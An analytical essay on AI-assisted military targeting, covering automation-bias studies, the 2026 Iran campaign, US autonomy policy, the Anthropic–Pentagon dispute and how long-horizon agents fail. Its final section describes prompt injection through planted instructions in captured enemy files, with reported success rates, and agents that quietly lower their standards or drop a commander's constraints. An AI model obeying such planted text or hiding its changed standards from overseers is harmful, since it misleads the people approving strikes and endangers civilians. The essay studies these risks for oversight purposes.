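This problem is older than language models. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew members, after the battery's software classified the plane as an enemy missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of friendly air traffic, and their training had taught them to trust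 the system. The crew made the decision to fire, but they had almost no other information to check the software's classification against.

### What experiments on automation bias have found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a preregistered survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They gave a first answer, then could change it after receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst, depending on their group. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser sounded.

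In the experiment, people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the machine, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Trust also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser was described. The result is worrying for an army that gives large numbers of soldiers a short course in AI tools, because those soldiers may end up in the middle group. But the experiment compared different people at one moment rather than following them through training, so it is only weak evidence of what such a course would do. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives were at stake in their decisions.

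In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people controlled a simulated armed drone. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures of possible targets, each with a symbol for friend or enemy. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to decide from memory whether to fire. A robot then gave random advice. When it disagreed, most people reversed their decision, and accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

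The reversals weren't necessarily foolish, since a participant with a faint memory and no way to look again has some reason to give weight to a second opinion. The experiment is better evidence about reviewers who have no independent information than about people's general gullibility. Its conditions are much closer to those of an officer with one screen and fifteen seconds to decide than to those of an officer with a lawyer and the original imagery.

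Wrong advice from an AI can still mislead experts. A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six written cases and advice from a chatbot. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to judge AI output critically, and they could consult other sources. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored about 73 percent, compared with about 85 percent for the others. The trial was small and did not involve targeting, but it tested qualified people with a language model, which the aircraft and drone experiments did not.

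Reports from the war in Gaza describe the same tendency in real operations. Lavender, an Israeli system, marked people as suspected members of armed groups. Just Security cites reporting that operators often treated its recommendations as if they were human decisions. In *+972 Magazine* (2024), the journalist Yuval Abraham quoted intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. They said they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military disputed this account and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers were right, checking the target's sex could catch an error when Lavender had marked a woman, but it would miss every wrongly marked man, even if the officer checked carefully.

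An armed force can test how well its staff review proposals instead of relying on surveys and leaks. Airport security agencies insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and count how many the screeners find. In exercises, a targeting cell could insert proposals known to be wrong and count how many its reviewers reject, working at the pace and with the screens they would use in a war.

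### The figures from the Iran campaign

On March 2, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at a press briefing that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran (Department of War transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). The later totals below come from the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), which Central Command (CENTCOM) updated during the war.

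| Date | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours, from February 28 | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Day 13, March 12 | About 6,000 | About 420 |
| Day 29, March 28 | More than 11,000 | About 310 |
| Day 38, April 6 | More than 13,000 | About 220 |

The widely repeated figure of "13,000 targets in 38 days" comes from a total that CENTCOM gave on April 6. Caine repeated the total two days later, and The Washington Times (2026) put the period at 39 days. After March 28, when CENTCOM published an earlier total, forces struck about a fifth as many targets per day as they had at the start.

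People can review targets in parallel, so a high rate of targets does not show that no one reviewed them. The 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign average one every 86 seconds, a rate that both critics and admirers like to cite. Twenty people on duty around the clock would supply 28,800 minutes of work that day, or 28.8 minutes for each target. Keeping 20 people on duty all day takes about 40 people in twelve-hour shifts. With 200 people on duty, each target could get nearly five hours. Twenty is the size of the Army cell that used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024, and it is only an illustration here because the military has not published how many people reviewed targets in the Iran campaign.

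Much of the review happened before the war, so neither 86 seconds nor 28.8 minutes measures how carefully anyone looked. Caine said the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets, and mentioned hundreds of pre-planned targets in the first two days. Analysts could have spent a week in the autumn reviewing the file on a missile factory, leaving staff on February 28 only to check that nothing had changed. The first day's count reflects how many aircraft and missiles were ready more than how quickly people reviewed the files.

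Claims about what the software contributed have the same problem. CSIS calls the first day's strikes a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. An NPR broadcast preserved by Stealth Edit Watch called them nearly double the scale of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war, before Maven existed. These comparisons can't both be right unless they count different things.

Hurried review would be more likely for targets that came up during the war. Caine said on April 8 that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 were dynamic targets, which forces "immediately addressed", as LatestLY reported. That is an average of one about every 14 minutes, though they presumably came in bursts. But not all dynamic targets were necessarily new. In a briefing that Iran Watch reproduces, Hegseth described a dynamic target as one that changes while the crew is in the air because of improved intelligence. By that definition,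 a launcher that staff had studied for months would become a dynamic target if it moved to the next valley, and reviewers might need to check only its new location, not its identity.

More useful figures would be the median time from proposal to approval for dynamic targets alone and the share of proposals that reviewers rejected.

Officials have described AI's role in the campaign mostly by stating its limits. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* quotes the distinction between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. A source familiar with the Pentagon's use of Claude told The Independent that the model helped staff understand large volumes of intelligence reports, and that people chose the targets. CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) lists tasks closer to the decision: synthesising intelligence, helping to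 prioritise targets and building strike packages. Software that does all three supplies most of what the approving officer sees, so whether it supports or controls the decision depends on what else the officer can consult.

House defence committee leaders did not know how the military was using AI in the war, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, nevertheless told the outlet he was confident that a human was in the loop during strikes. He may be right, but even if a person approved all 13,000 targets, that alone would not show Congress whether any of the approvals was a real check.

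### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile struck a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The NPR broadcast identified it as an American Tomahawk and said it killed more than 165 people, most of them schoolgirls. A preliminary military investigation found that the strike probably resulted from outdated intelligence, but did not publicly establish that AI had any part in it.

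People quickly suspected AI because the strike happened on the day the military was crediting Maven with unprecedented speed. NBC News reported that Democrats in Congress had asked the Pentagon about AI's role, and the website Awesome Agents claimed in a headline that AI had probably caused the bombing. But an old record can mislead a person using a paper map as easily as it can mislead a language model. Software might have retrieved the record and ranked it highly, or it might have played no part in choosing the target. A program that compared the record with recent imagery might also have prevented the strike, but perhaps nobody ran one.

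To settle the question, investigators would have to publish when someone last checked the record, whether any software proposed or ranked the target, and what the approving officer saw. Even if no software proposed or ranked the target, the strike would still matter for the design of agents, because agents draw on the same databases.

The finding is also a reason not to rely too heavily on prepared target lists. The use of a Tomahawk on the opening morning and the old information about the site suggest that staff had chosen the target in advance, though the preliminary finding does not confirm this. If they had, a lack of time that day may have had little to do with the error. Analysts could have had months to study the site, but even careful work can't detect later changes to a building. The missing check was a simple one, in which someone looks at a recent picture of each site shortly before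 launch. Checking 1,000 targets at five minutes each would take about 83 hours of work, which 20 people could finish in a little over four hours.

### The September hearing

At a September 16 hearing on military AI, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI has shaped (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing was a poor source on how officers actually review targets.

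One witness, Feldstein (2026), had argued in May in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* that the scale of AI-enabled fighting in Iran would test the limits of protecting civilians. Another, Deborah Brown, came from Human Rights Watch. Its June report, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), argues more specifically that attacks at great speed and scale can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible, and that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets can't use the lack of time as an excuse.

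It matters whether a military chose the pace that limits review. An air defence crew cannot choose when a missile arrives, but in the opening strikes on Iran, the United States and Israel chose the day and could have struck fewer targets on it. Striking fewer would have had a military disadvantage, since surprise protects pilots and keeps launchers from dispersing, and a commander might reasonably accept less review to preserve surprise. But whoever sets the pace is then deciding how much risk to civilians is acceptable, and the officer who approves the strikes has to work within that decision.

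### Davidovic's argument that later approval is empty

More time and a recent photograph would help the officer check what the agent presents, but Davidovic argues that such improvements do not address the main problem when language-model agents assemble the intelligence. Nearly all international proposals require some human judgement in the kill chain, though they disagree about its purpose. Davidovic's argument starts from a minimum standard, that a person's judgement must form part of the ordinary explanation of why forces struck one target and not another.

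That explanation normally covers what the commander wanted and what the data showed. According to Davidovic, an agent takes over much of both. It decides which sensor to use next and when to ask a person for help. It interprets conflicting reports and breaks the commander's intent into smaller goals that it can reorder. Its memory can also change its standards. In one of her examples, an agent recalls that tree shade once altered the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, so it goes ahead with lower confidence than usual. An officer who sees only "launcher, confirmed" would not learn that the agent had lowered its standard.

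If the agent has done all this, nearly everything that explains the strike has happened before the officer approves it. Davidovic calls this approval "window-dressing". She thinks people can meaningfully reduce the risks of some military AI, such as image-recognition software that identifies targets for attack drones. The problem comes from agents that decide what to look for and what the findings mean.

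She argues that human judgement during the agent's design and testing is not enough. She accepts that a person need not decide at every step, but says that an agent which rewrites its plan as the situation changes ends up too far from its developers' intentions for those intentions to explain the result. She also argues that people could not follow the agent as it works, because it processes far too much. They would need another agent to watch it, and that agent would have to interpret things too.

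Another of her examples shows the limits of the argument. A commander tells an agent that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks which. The agent finds a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes in images from three cameras. An officer can open the images and check whether the blue is there, and whether it is a jacket or a tarpaulin. The officer can't easily see the truck that the agent ruled out an hour ago, or the witness report that it rated unreliable. Approval can therefore catch false evidence that the agent displays, but it misses most omissions.

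The argument is therefore most persuasive when the agent's summary is the officer's only view of the battlefield. It is weaker when the officer has another source of information, such as the camera operator in the launcher case. But every such source requires staff and time, and saving those is the main reason to buy the agent. A force under pressure will be tempted to remove these sources one by one, since on most days checking them reveals no errors.

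#### Commanders have always delegated

Generals have never read all the intelligence themselves. Staff officers chose what to put in the briefing, interpreted vague orders and left things out, and nobody concluded that the general's approval was meaningless. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, builds on this tradition, in which commanders state their intent and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Nichols wants the Pentagon to organise AI agents in the same way, with human commanders who hold all the authority and bear all the risk.

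The reply shows that an approver can depend on other people's selections and still do something worthwhile, but it doesn't quite meet Davidovic's standard. In her comparison with the prosecutor, a police officer left out the alibi. The officer's judgement, not the prosecutor's, explains the wrongful charge, and a court can question the officer. If agents replace the staff, there may be nobody in the chain whose judgement explains the omission. Nichols concedes part of this, accepting that an agent, unlike a person, doesn't become answerable for a position it takes up.

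Delegation by intent also requires the commander to know what a subordinate can do. With people, one ability is a fair guide to others, so a captain who can plan a river crossing can presumably count trucks. Nichols uses task results from the evaluator METR to point out that models' abilities are far more uneven. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols therefore wants commanders to qualify agents task by task. That is sensible, but an order given by intent lets the agent decide which tasks to perform, and it may choose one on which nobody has tested it.

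Human analysts with different training sometimes disagree in front of the commander, which shows the commander that the evidence is weak. AI agents that run on the same model are more likely to misread the evidence in the same way and present a unanimous conclusion, so the commander may not get that warning.

Nichols's own experience of commanding agents comes from a hobby. He runs dozens of them in his basement to find underpriced computer hardware before scalpers can buy it. They act within his intent even when he can't be reached, which is fair evidence that the method can work, though all he loses from a misunderstanding is a graphics card.

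#### Machines may make fewer mistakes than tired staff

Stanley told Congress that before Maven, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. He said advanced AI can go through vast amounts of data faster than any analyst alone, and often more accurately. The reviewers on duty were seldom well rested, so comparing an agent with a well-rested reviewer is unrealistic.

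Software could also look for reasons not to strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties* describes a Palantir application with optional AI that scans unstructured data for signs of civilians near a target, which takes too long to do by hand in a fast targeting cycle. This was a vendor's demonstration, not evidence that the tool reduces deaths. But such a tool would give a reviewer a basis for objecting, provided it did not rely on the same selection of data as the agent that proposed the strike.

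A more accurate system can lead to more wrong strikes if people review its output less carefully. Suppose tired staff misidentify 5 targets in 100, but their colleagues know they are tired and catch four of the five errors, so one wrong strike gets through. An agent misidentifies only 2 in 100, but it is right so often that reviewers stop looking closely and catch one error in ten, so 1.8 wrong strikes per 100 targets get through. If the agent's speed also leads the force to attack five times as many targets, the total rises from one wrong strike to nine.

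If the agent made only 1 mistake in 200, it would cause fewer wrong strikes per 100 targets than the tired staff, even if nobody reviewed its outputs. Testing is needed to show whether real agents can identify targets that accurately in a war, against an enemy who is trying to deceive them. Accuracy also serves only one of the purposes that Davidovic lists for human judgement. A sufficiently accurate machine should satisfy people who want human judgement for safety. Others want somebody to be responsible for each death, or think that leaving the decision to a machine offends the dignity of the person it kills, and a lower error rate addresses neither concern.

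Davidovic's practical conclusion is closer to the tired-staff reply than one might expect. She thinks a ban on these agents is unrealistic. She wants armed forces to stop relying on human approval as their main protection where it can't work, and to put more effort into testing and into limits that no language model interprets. For the launcher agent, one such limit could be ordinary code that blocks any strike proposal from reaching the officer unless the newest image of the site is less than an hour old.

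## Which rules require a human decision

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each strike. Its latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not apply to cyber agents or to software that is not part of a weapon.

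### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" demands

The directive deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgement depends on the conditions in which a weapon operates. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while a staff planning to destroy a bridge may have a week, so no minimum review time would suit both. But the directive also gives an officer who has fifteen seconds to review each target no basis for objecting that the time is too short.

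The directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and attack targets on their own, but officials sometimes describe it as stricter than that. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official maintains that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) treats the supposed requirement for a human in the loop as a myth. He was responsible for updating the directive at the Pentagon in 2022.

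The directive is more specific about the weapons themselves:

- Testers must try them in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input.
- The controls must show trained operators which actions they need to perform, which ones the system will perform, and how to switch functions off.
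- The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs are two of the three both times. The third is the undersecretary for research before development and the undersecretary for acquisition before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

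Many weapons are exempt. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or vessels by firing at equipment. They also cover weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. A system that shoots down drones approaching an air base while an operator watches would probably be exempt.

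Under the directive, an operator can select a particular formation of tanks as a target, but not a whole class such as one model of tank. Someone who orders drones to destroy any launcher in the valley has therefore not selected a target, and the fleet would count as an autonomous weapon. Cases between these two are less clear. Just Security describes a swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear under the directive whether the drones may hunt them one by one.

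Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously. An attack drone with such a mode would need the review even if its users always kept a person in the loop.

### Where targeting software falls

The directive probably doesn't cover a program that writes strike options on a headquarters computer but fires no weapons, because it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention and rank them. The directive can therefore cover software that identifies and ranks targets if it is part of a weapon, but probably not if it is a separate program serving every weapon in the region.

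Palantir's direct link from targeting software to an aircraft's fire-control computer makes it harder to separate the software from the weapon. A lawyer could argue that software which sends a target to the computer that aims a missile is part of the weapon. The directive's requirements for testing, training and controls would then apply, but senior review would not be required, because an officer would still select each target.

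| Version of the launcher case | Probable status | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes options and staff pass on the order | Not a weapon system, so outside the directive | No |
| The officer's approval sends the target straight to the weapon | Arguably part of a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| The agent orders the strike unless someone cancels within sixty seconds | Part of an autonomous weapon with a supervising operator | Yes |
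| Armed drones attack any launcher they find in the valley | Autonomous weapon | Yes |
| The agent disables the launcher's computer network | Cyber capability, so outside the directive | No |

Under the directive, switching the agent's strike-order tool from "confirm" to "automatic" would turn the agent and the rocket battery into an autonomous weapon that three senior officials have to approve. Combatant commanders are responsible for ensuring that nobody makes this change without approval, so they need to know who controls the setting.

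There is a sensible reason to leave targeting software out, which is that maps and weather forecasts also influence strikes, and three very busy Pentagon officials can't review them all. The law of war still applies to anyone who uses the software, as do five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted for AI in 2020. One principle calls for AI with "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. That principle works well for a program that detects tanks but is much harder to apply to a general assistant that soldiers adapt to jobs its developers never considered.

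The exclusion also matters when a new model replaces an old one. An autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs a new review if a change to its algorithms takes it beyond what the officials approved. If Maven is not a weapon system, the directive did not require such a review when the Pentagon replaced Claude with other models.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and to review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The memorandum gives few instructions for the new text, except that it should ensure respect for the chain of command and fit the memorandum's own policies.

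One of those policies is that national security AI must be controllable. The memorandum defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it as needed. A system that acts unless a supervisor stops it could meet that definition. The Pentagon could therefore comply without requiring anyone to approve a strike beforehand, although the memorandum does not prevent it from keeping or adding such a requirement.

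A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in countries that host them. Those countries might then close their bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy who understood this could try to trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an attack. Two of Gallego's six questions to Hegseth covered AI that only supports decisions, which the directive probably excludes. He wanted answers by June 26. He had received none when NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter.

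Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first and that his team had drafted the 2023 text to adapt to new technology. Armed forces have a strong interest in weapons that don't hit their own side, but that interest gives less protection to civilians in an enemy country.

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) object that the memorandum demands reliable AI without naming an office to ensure it or directing any money to the work. They are largely right. The memorandum orders officials to produce standard testing methods within 120 days, but it does not specify who must test each new model before troops use it. The Pentagon's January strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time for testing.

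No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the text without releasing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine earlier in the year.

### The revised targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which guides staffs from all the services in running the targeting cycle. Bloomberg revealed the change in late June after seeing internal documents. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) reports that the doctrine describes a future shift from today's "human in the loop" systems to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) describes a narrower change, in which AI could start certain steps of the targeting process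 under a human supervisor.

Wondrasek, who writes for a software company's blog, concludes that people can no longer assume a human always pulls the trigger, but the quoted words don't establish that. An "action" could be an attack, a database search, or a tool call that diverts a drone. Amoussou reports that the Pentagon told Bloomberg its AI tools do not autonomously select or strike targets, and that military leaders still make the decisions on force.

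If the doctrine lets AI start only the search for targets, it describes roughly what Agent Network is for. If it lets AI start strikes, the Pentagon's statement is misleading, and any weapon that attacked on the software's order would generally need senior review under the directive. Publishing the passage would settle the question. The revision was probably not a hurried response to the war with Iran, because the Joint Staff said it had taken several years and drew on lessons from past operations.

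### What Congress has drafted

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, but it could not rewrite a law. The defence act for fiscal 2027 might turn parts of the directive into one. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10. As Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, explains, the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing senior review, while urging the Pentagon to make as much use of the technology as it can. It would add several requirements:

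- Operators must be able to supervise a system, step in, stop it and take manual control.
- The military must keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.
- The Pentagon must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI must not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Investigators could use such records to answer some of the questions the Minab strike left open. For a language-model agent, they would need the material it retrieved and the tool calls it made. The model's written explanation would not be enough, because a model can give a plausible reason that did not affect its answer.

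According to NOTUS, the Senate text would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement. That would cover software that only proposes targets, but the text doesn't specify what the judgement must involve. Wondrasek describes a more concrete proposal by Eli Talbert, under which the analyst who finds a target could not also be the commander who authorises the attack. It would also require the software to hide its confidence score until the analyst had recorded a first judgement, which should make it harder for the analyst to defer to the software.

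The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon but is clearer about which software it covers. It would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The listed uses include target development and the choice of weapons, so Maven would almost certainly be covered.

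Even a strict law would depend on people to check that the military follows it. The Senate draft gives much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

Neither draft was law in early December, so the provisions on human judgement could still change. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* reports that Congress was still weighing chip-export rules for the act on December 3.

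### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

For a few months, Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon set a firmer limit on autonomous weapons than the directive did. It barred the Pentagon from using Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, Hegseth ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to add that phrase to its contract or drop the two limits, which the Pentagon had previously accepted, according to CSIS.

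The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which required other contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

"Any lawful use" permits a great deal, because the law places no explicit limits on where in the kill chain a force may use AI, as ABC17 News noted in its coverage of the Iran strikes. Attackers must still distinguish fighters from civilians, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive. But a fully autonomous weapon that met those requirements would be lawful, so "any lawful use" could not replace Anthropic's limit.

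According to CNAS (2026), the Pentagon argued that it needed the most capable AI, without a company's guardrails, to stay ahead of competitors. Officials also say that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. If a crew wants to switch a missile defence system to automatic during an attack, nobody should have to ask a software company's lawyers whether that counts as a fully autonomous weapon. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide how a country defends itself.

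Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of weapons that autonomously select people to kill. The company also had doubts about its own product. According to Defense One (2026), one official was most worried that Anthropic had not validated Claude for compiling target lists. The company did not know how the military was using its tools, and learned only after the January 3 raid in Venezuela that they had been used in planning it. A developer that knows where its model fails has good reason to object to some uses, but a contract gives it little control over uses it can't see.

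Anthropic's disputed limit concerned weapons that act without a person. It would not have addressed the worry about target lists, because Maven's users had a person approve the targets. The directive had the same gap, since it also applied to the weapon and set no conditions for the software that advises the person who approves the strike. Claude remained in use in Maven during the war with Iran, after the Pentagon had broken with Anthropic.

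Anthropic challenged the designation in court on free speech and due process grounds, according to the Brennan Center. CSIS described the early results as mixed. In preliminary rulings, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a designation under a separate law. Even a final victory would remove the label but not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude again.

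OpenAI, Google and SpaceX took the work instead, agreeing to supply models for classified networks, and on May 1 the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. OpenAI published part of its agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

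That exception restricts only what the rules it refers to restrict, and the directive allows autonomous weapons that pass review. OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud, not on the weapons. This keeps a model out of a drone's onboard computer, but a model in the cloud could still send the drone an order.

The June memorandum later turned much of the Pentagon's position into government policy. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. A supplier could switch off a system in the middle of a war, but the Pentagon could guard against that by running the model on its own computers, without giving up a written ban on particular uses.

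### What the international texts ask for

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The UN's New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. Just Security attributes the lack of progress partly to disagreement over how to define them. The negotiators' 2025 draft covers weapon systems that can select and engage a target without human intervention, and calls for human judgement and control suited to the context. An agent that gives an officer three options and waits for the officer to choose would fall outside the draft's definition.

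The REAIM summits, a series of intergovernmental meetings on responsible military AI, have a much broader scope. The non-binding *Blueprint for Action* from the 2024 summit in Seoul calls for appropriate human involvement in military AI generally, including software that supports decisions. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China were not among them.

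An earlier American initiative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, also covers decision-support systems. Nearly 60 countries had signed it by late 2024, according to Wondrasek, but it is voluntary too. The one international text that might become binding does not cover targeting agents, so only voluntary ones apply to them.

Human Rights Watch wants each state to write into its doctrine how it will maintain the standard of civilian protection when it uses AI in attacks. It fears that the standard will fall as armed forces get used to limited human judgement and substitute probabilities for decisions that the law requires. For example, an agent might estimate a 90 percent chance that a warehouse holds a launcher. However accurate that estimate is, someone still has to decide whether destroying the launcher justifies the likely deaths in the house next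 door.

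## How agents fail and what testing can show

The Pentagon's directive, the drafts in Congress and the announcement of Agent Network all rely on testing to control these systems. Testing is better suited to a missile fuse, which should do the same thing every time, than to an agent, which chooses most of its steps as it goes. An agent's mistake at one step also becomes part of the evidence it uses for the next.

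### How a long task goes wrong

An agent can start from the wrong goal. Suppose a commander tells it to keep up the pressure on an enemy brigade's supplies, and intends this to mean keeping closed the one bridge the brigade depends on. The agent measures pressure by the number of trucks destroyed, so it moves the drones from the bridge to a busy depot. Officers who see the drones leave may assume that new intelligence prompted the move. Richard and colleagues point out that a sensible change of priorities and a misreading of the commander's intent can look identical from outside.

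An early error can also distort an agent's later conclusions. An agent might record a walled yard as a launcher depot in the second step of a search. Ten steps later, drone video shows workers unloading bottled water there, and the agent concludes that the launchers must be under the roof. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors like this through 95 failed runs in which teams of agents answered questions or wrote programs. The error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven of them. Some agents retried or changed their plans, but none fully removed the error. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model traced the errors. Where human labels existed, the model placed the error within one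 step of the labelled position 59 percent of the time.

An enemy can write some of what an agent reads. A laptop left for American troops to capture might hold a false report of a missile store beside a clinic. It might also hold a line telling any software that processes the file to mark a real missile store as destroyed. The false report could fool a human analyst too, but an analyst wouldn't follow instructions found in a captured file. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents with planted instructions. Attacks compromised 19.6 percent of runs on average, and no model explicitly refused more than 1 percent of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5 and 8.5 percent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

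Even a 0.5 percent success rate gives an enemy about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts. Real attempts might succeed less often than those in the competition, because competitors could see the whole conversation, which an enemy usually can't. Checking the format of incoming files gives little protection, because a planted sentence is valid text.

Memory failures develop more slowly. Many agents on long tasks periodically replace their notes with a summary. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to recall twelve facts after several rounds of summarizing. It recalled between 33 and 56 percent of them, compared with about 95 percent when it could look up the original notes. Suppose that at six in the morning a commander forbids strikes within 500 metres of a clinic, and nothing near the clinic comes up until late afternoon.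 By then the summaries may have dropped the order. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, warns of this risk, since a rule that never comes up can look irrelevant until the agent breaks it. An agent can also keep outdated information, such as the old position of an artillery battery that moved last night.

Agents that share a job can each do their part well and still produce a plan that fails. For example, one agent schedules an air strike for noon that relies on a refuelling tanker over the coast, while a maintenance agent grounds the same tanker at eleven. Each plan passes its own checks, and the conflict appears only when somebody compares the two timetables.

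### The arithmetic of a chain

If each of 20 steps has a 99 percent chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. At 69 steps, the chance that all are right drops below half.

In real runs, an agent's step is more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent.

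Errors therefore come in bunches, which makes perfect runs more common. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, a 20-step run contains 0.2 errors on average. If those errors always came in bunches of four, about 5 percent of runs would contain four errors each and the other 95 percent would be perfect, compared with 82 percent if errors were independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found the same tendency in a simulated game, where multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimated how often runs were perfect. More perfect runs help a commander, but staff who have seen a long series of them are less likely to spot a bad one.

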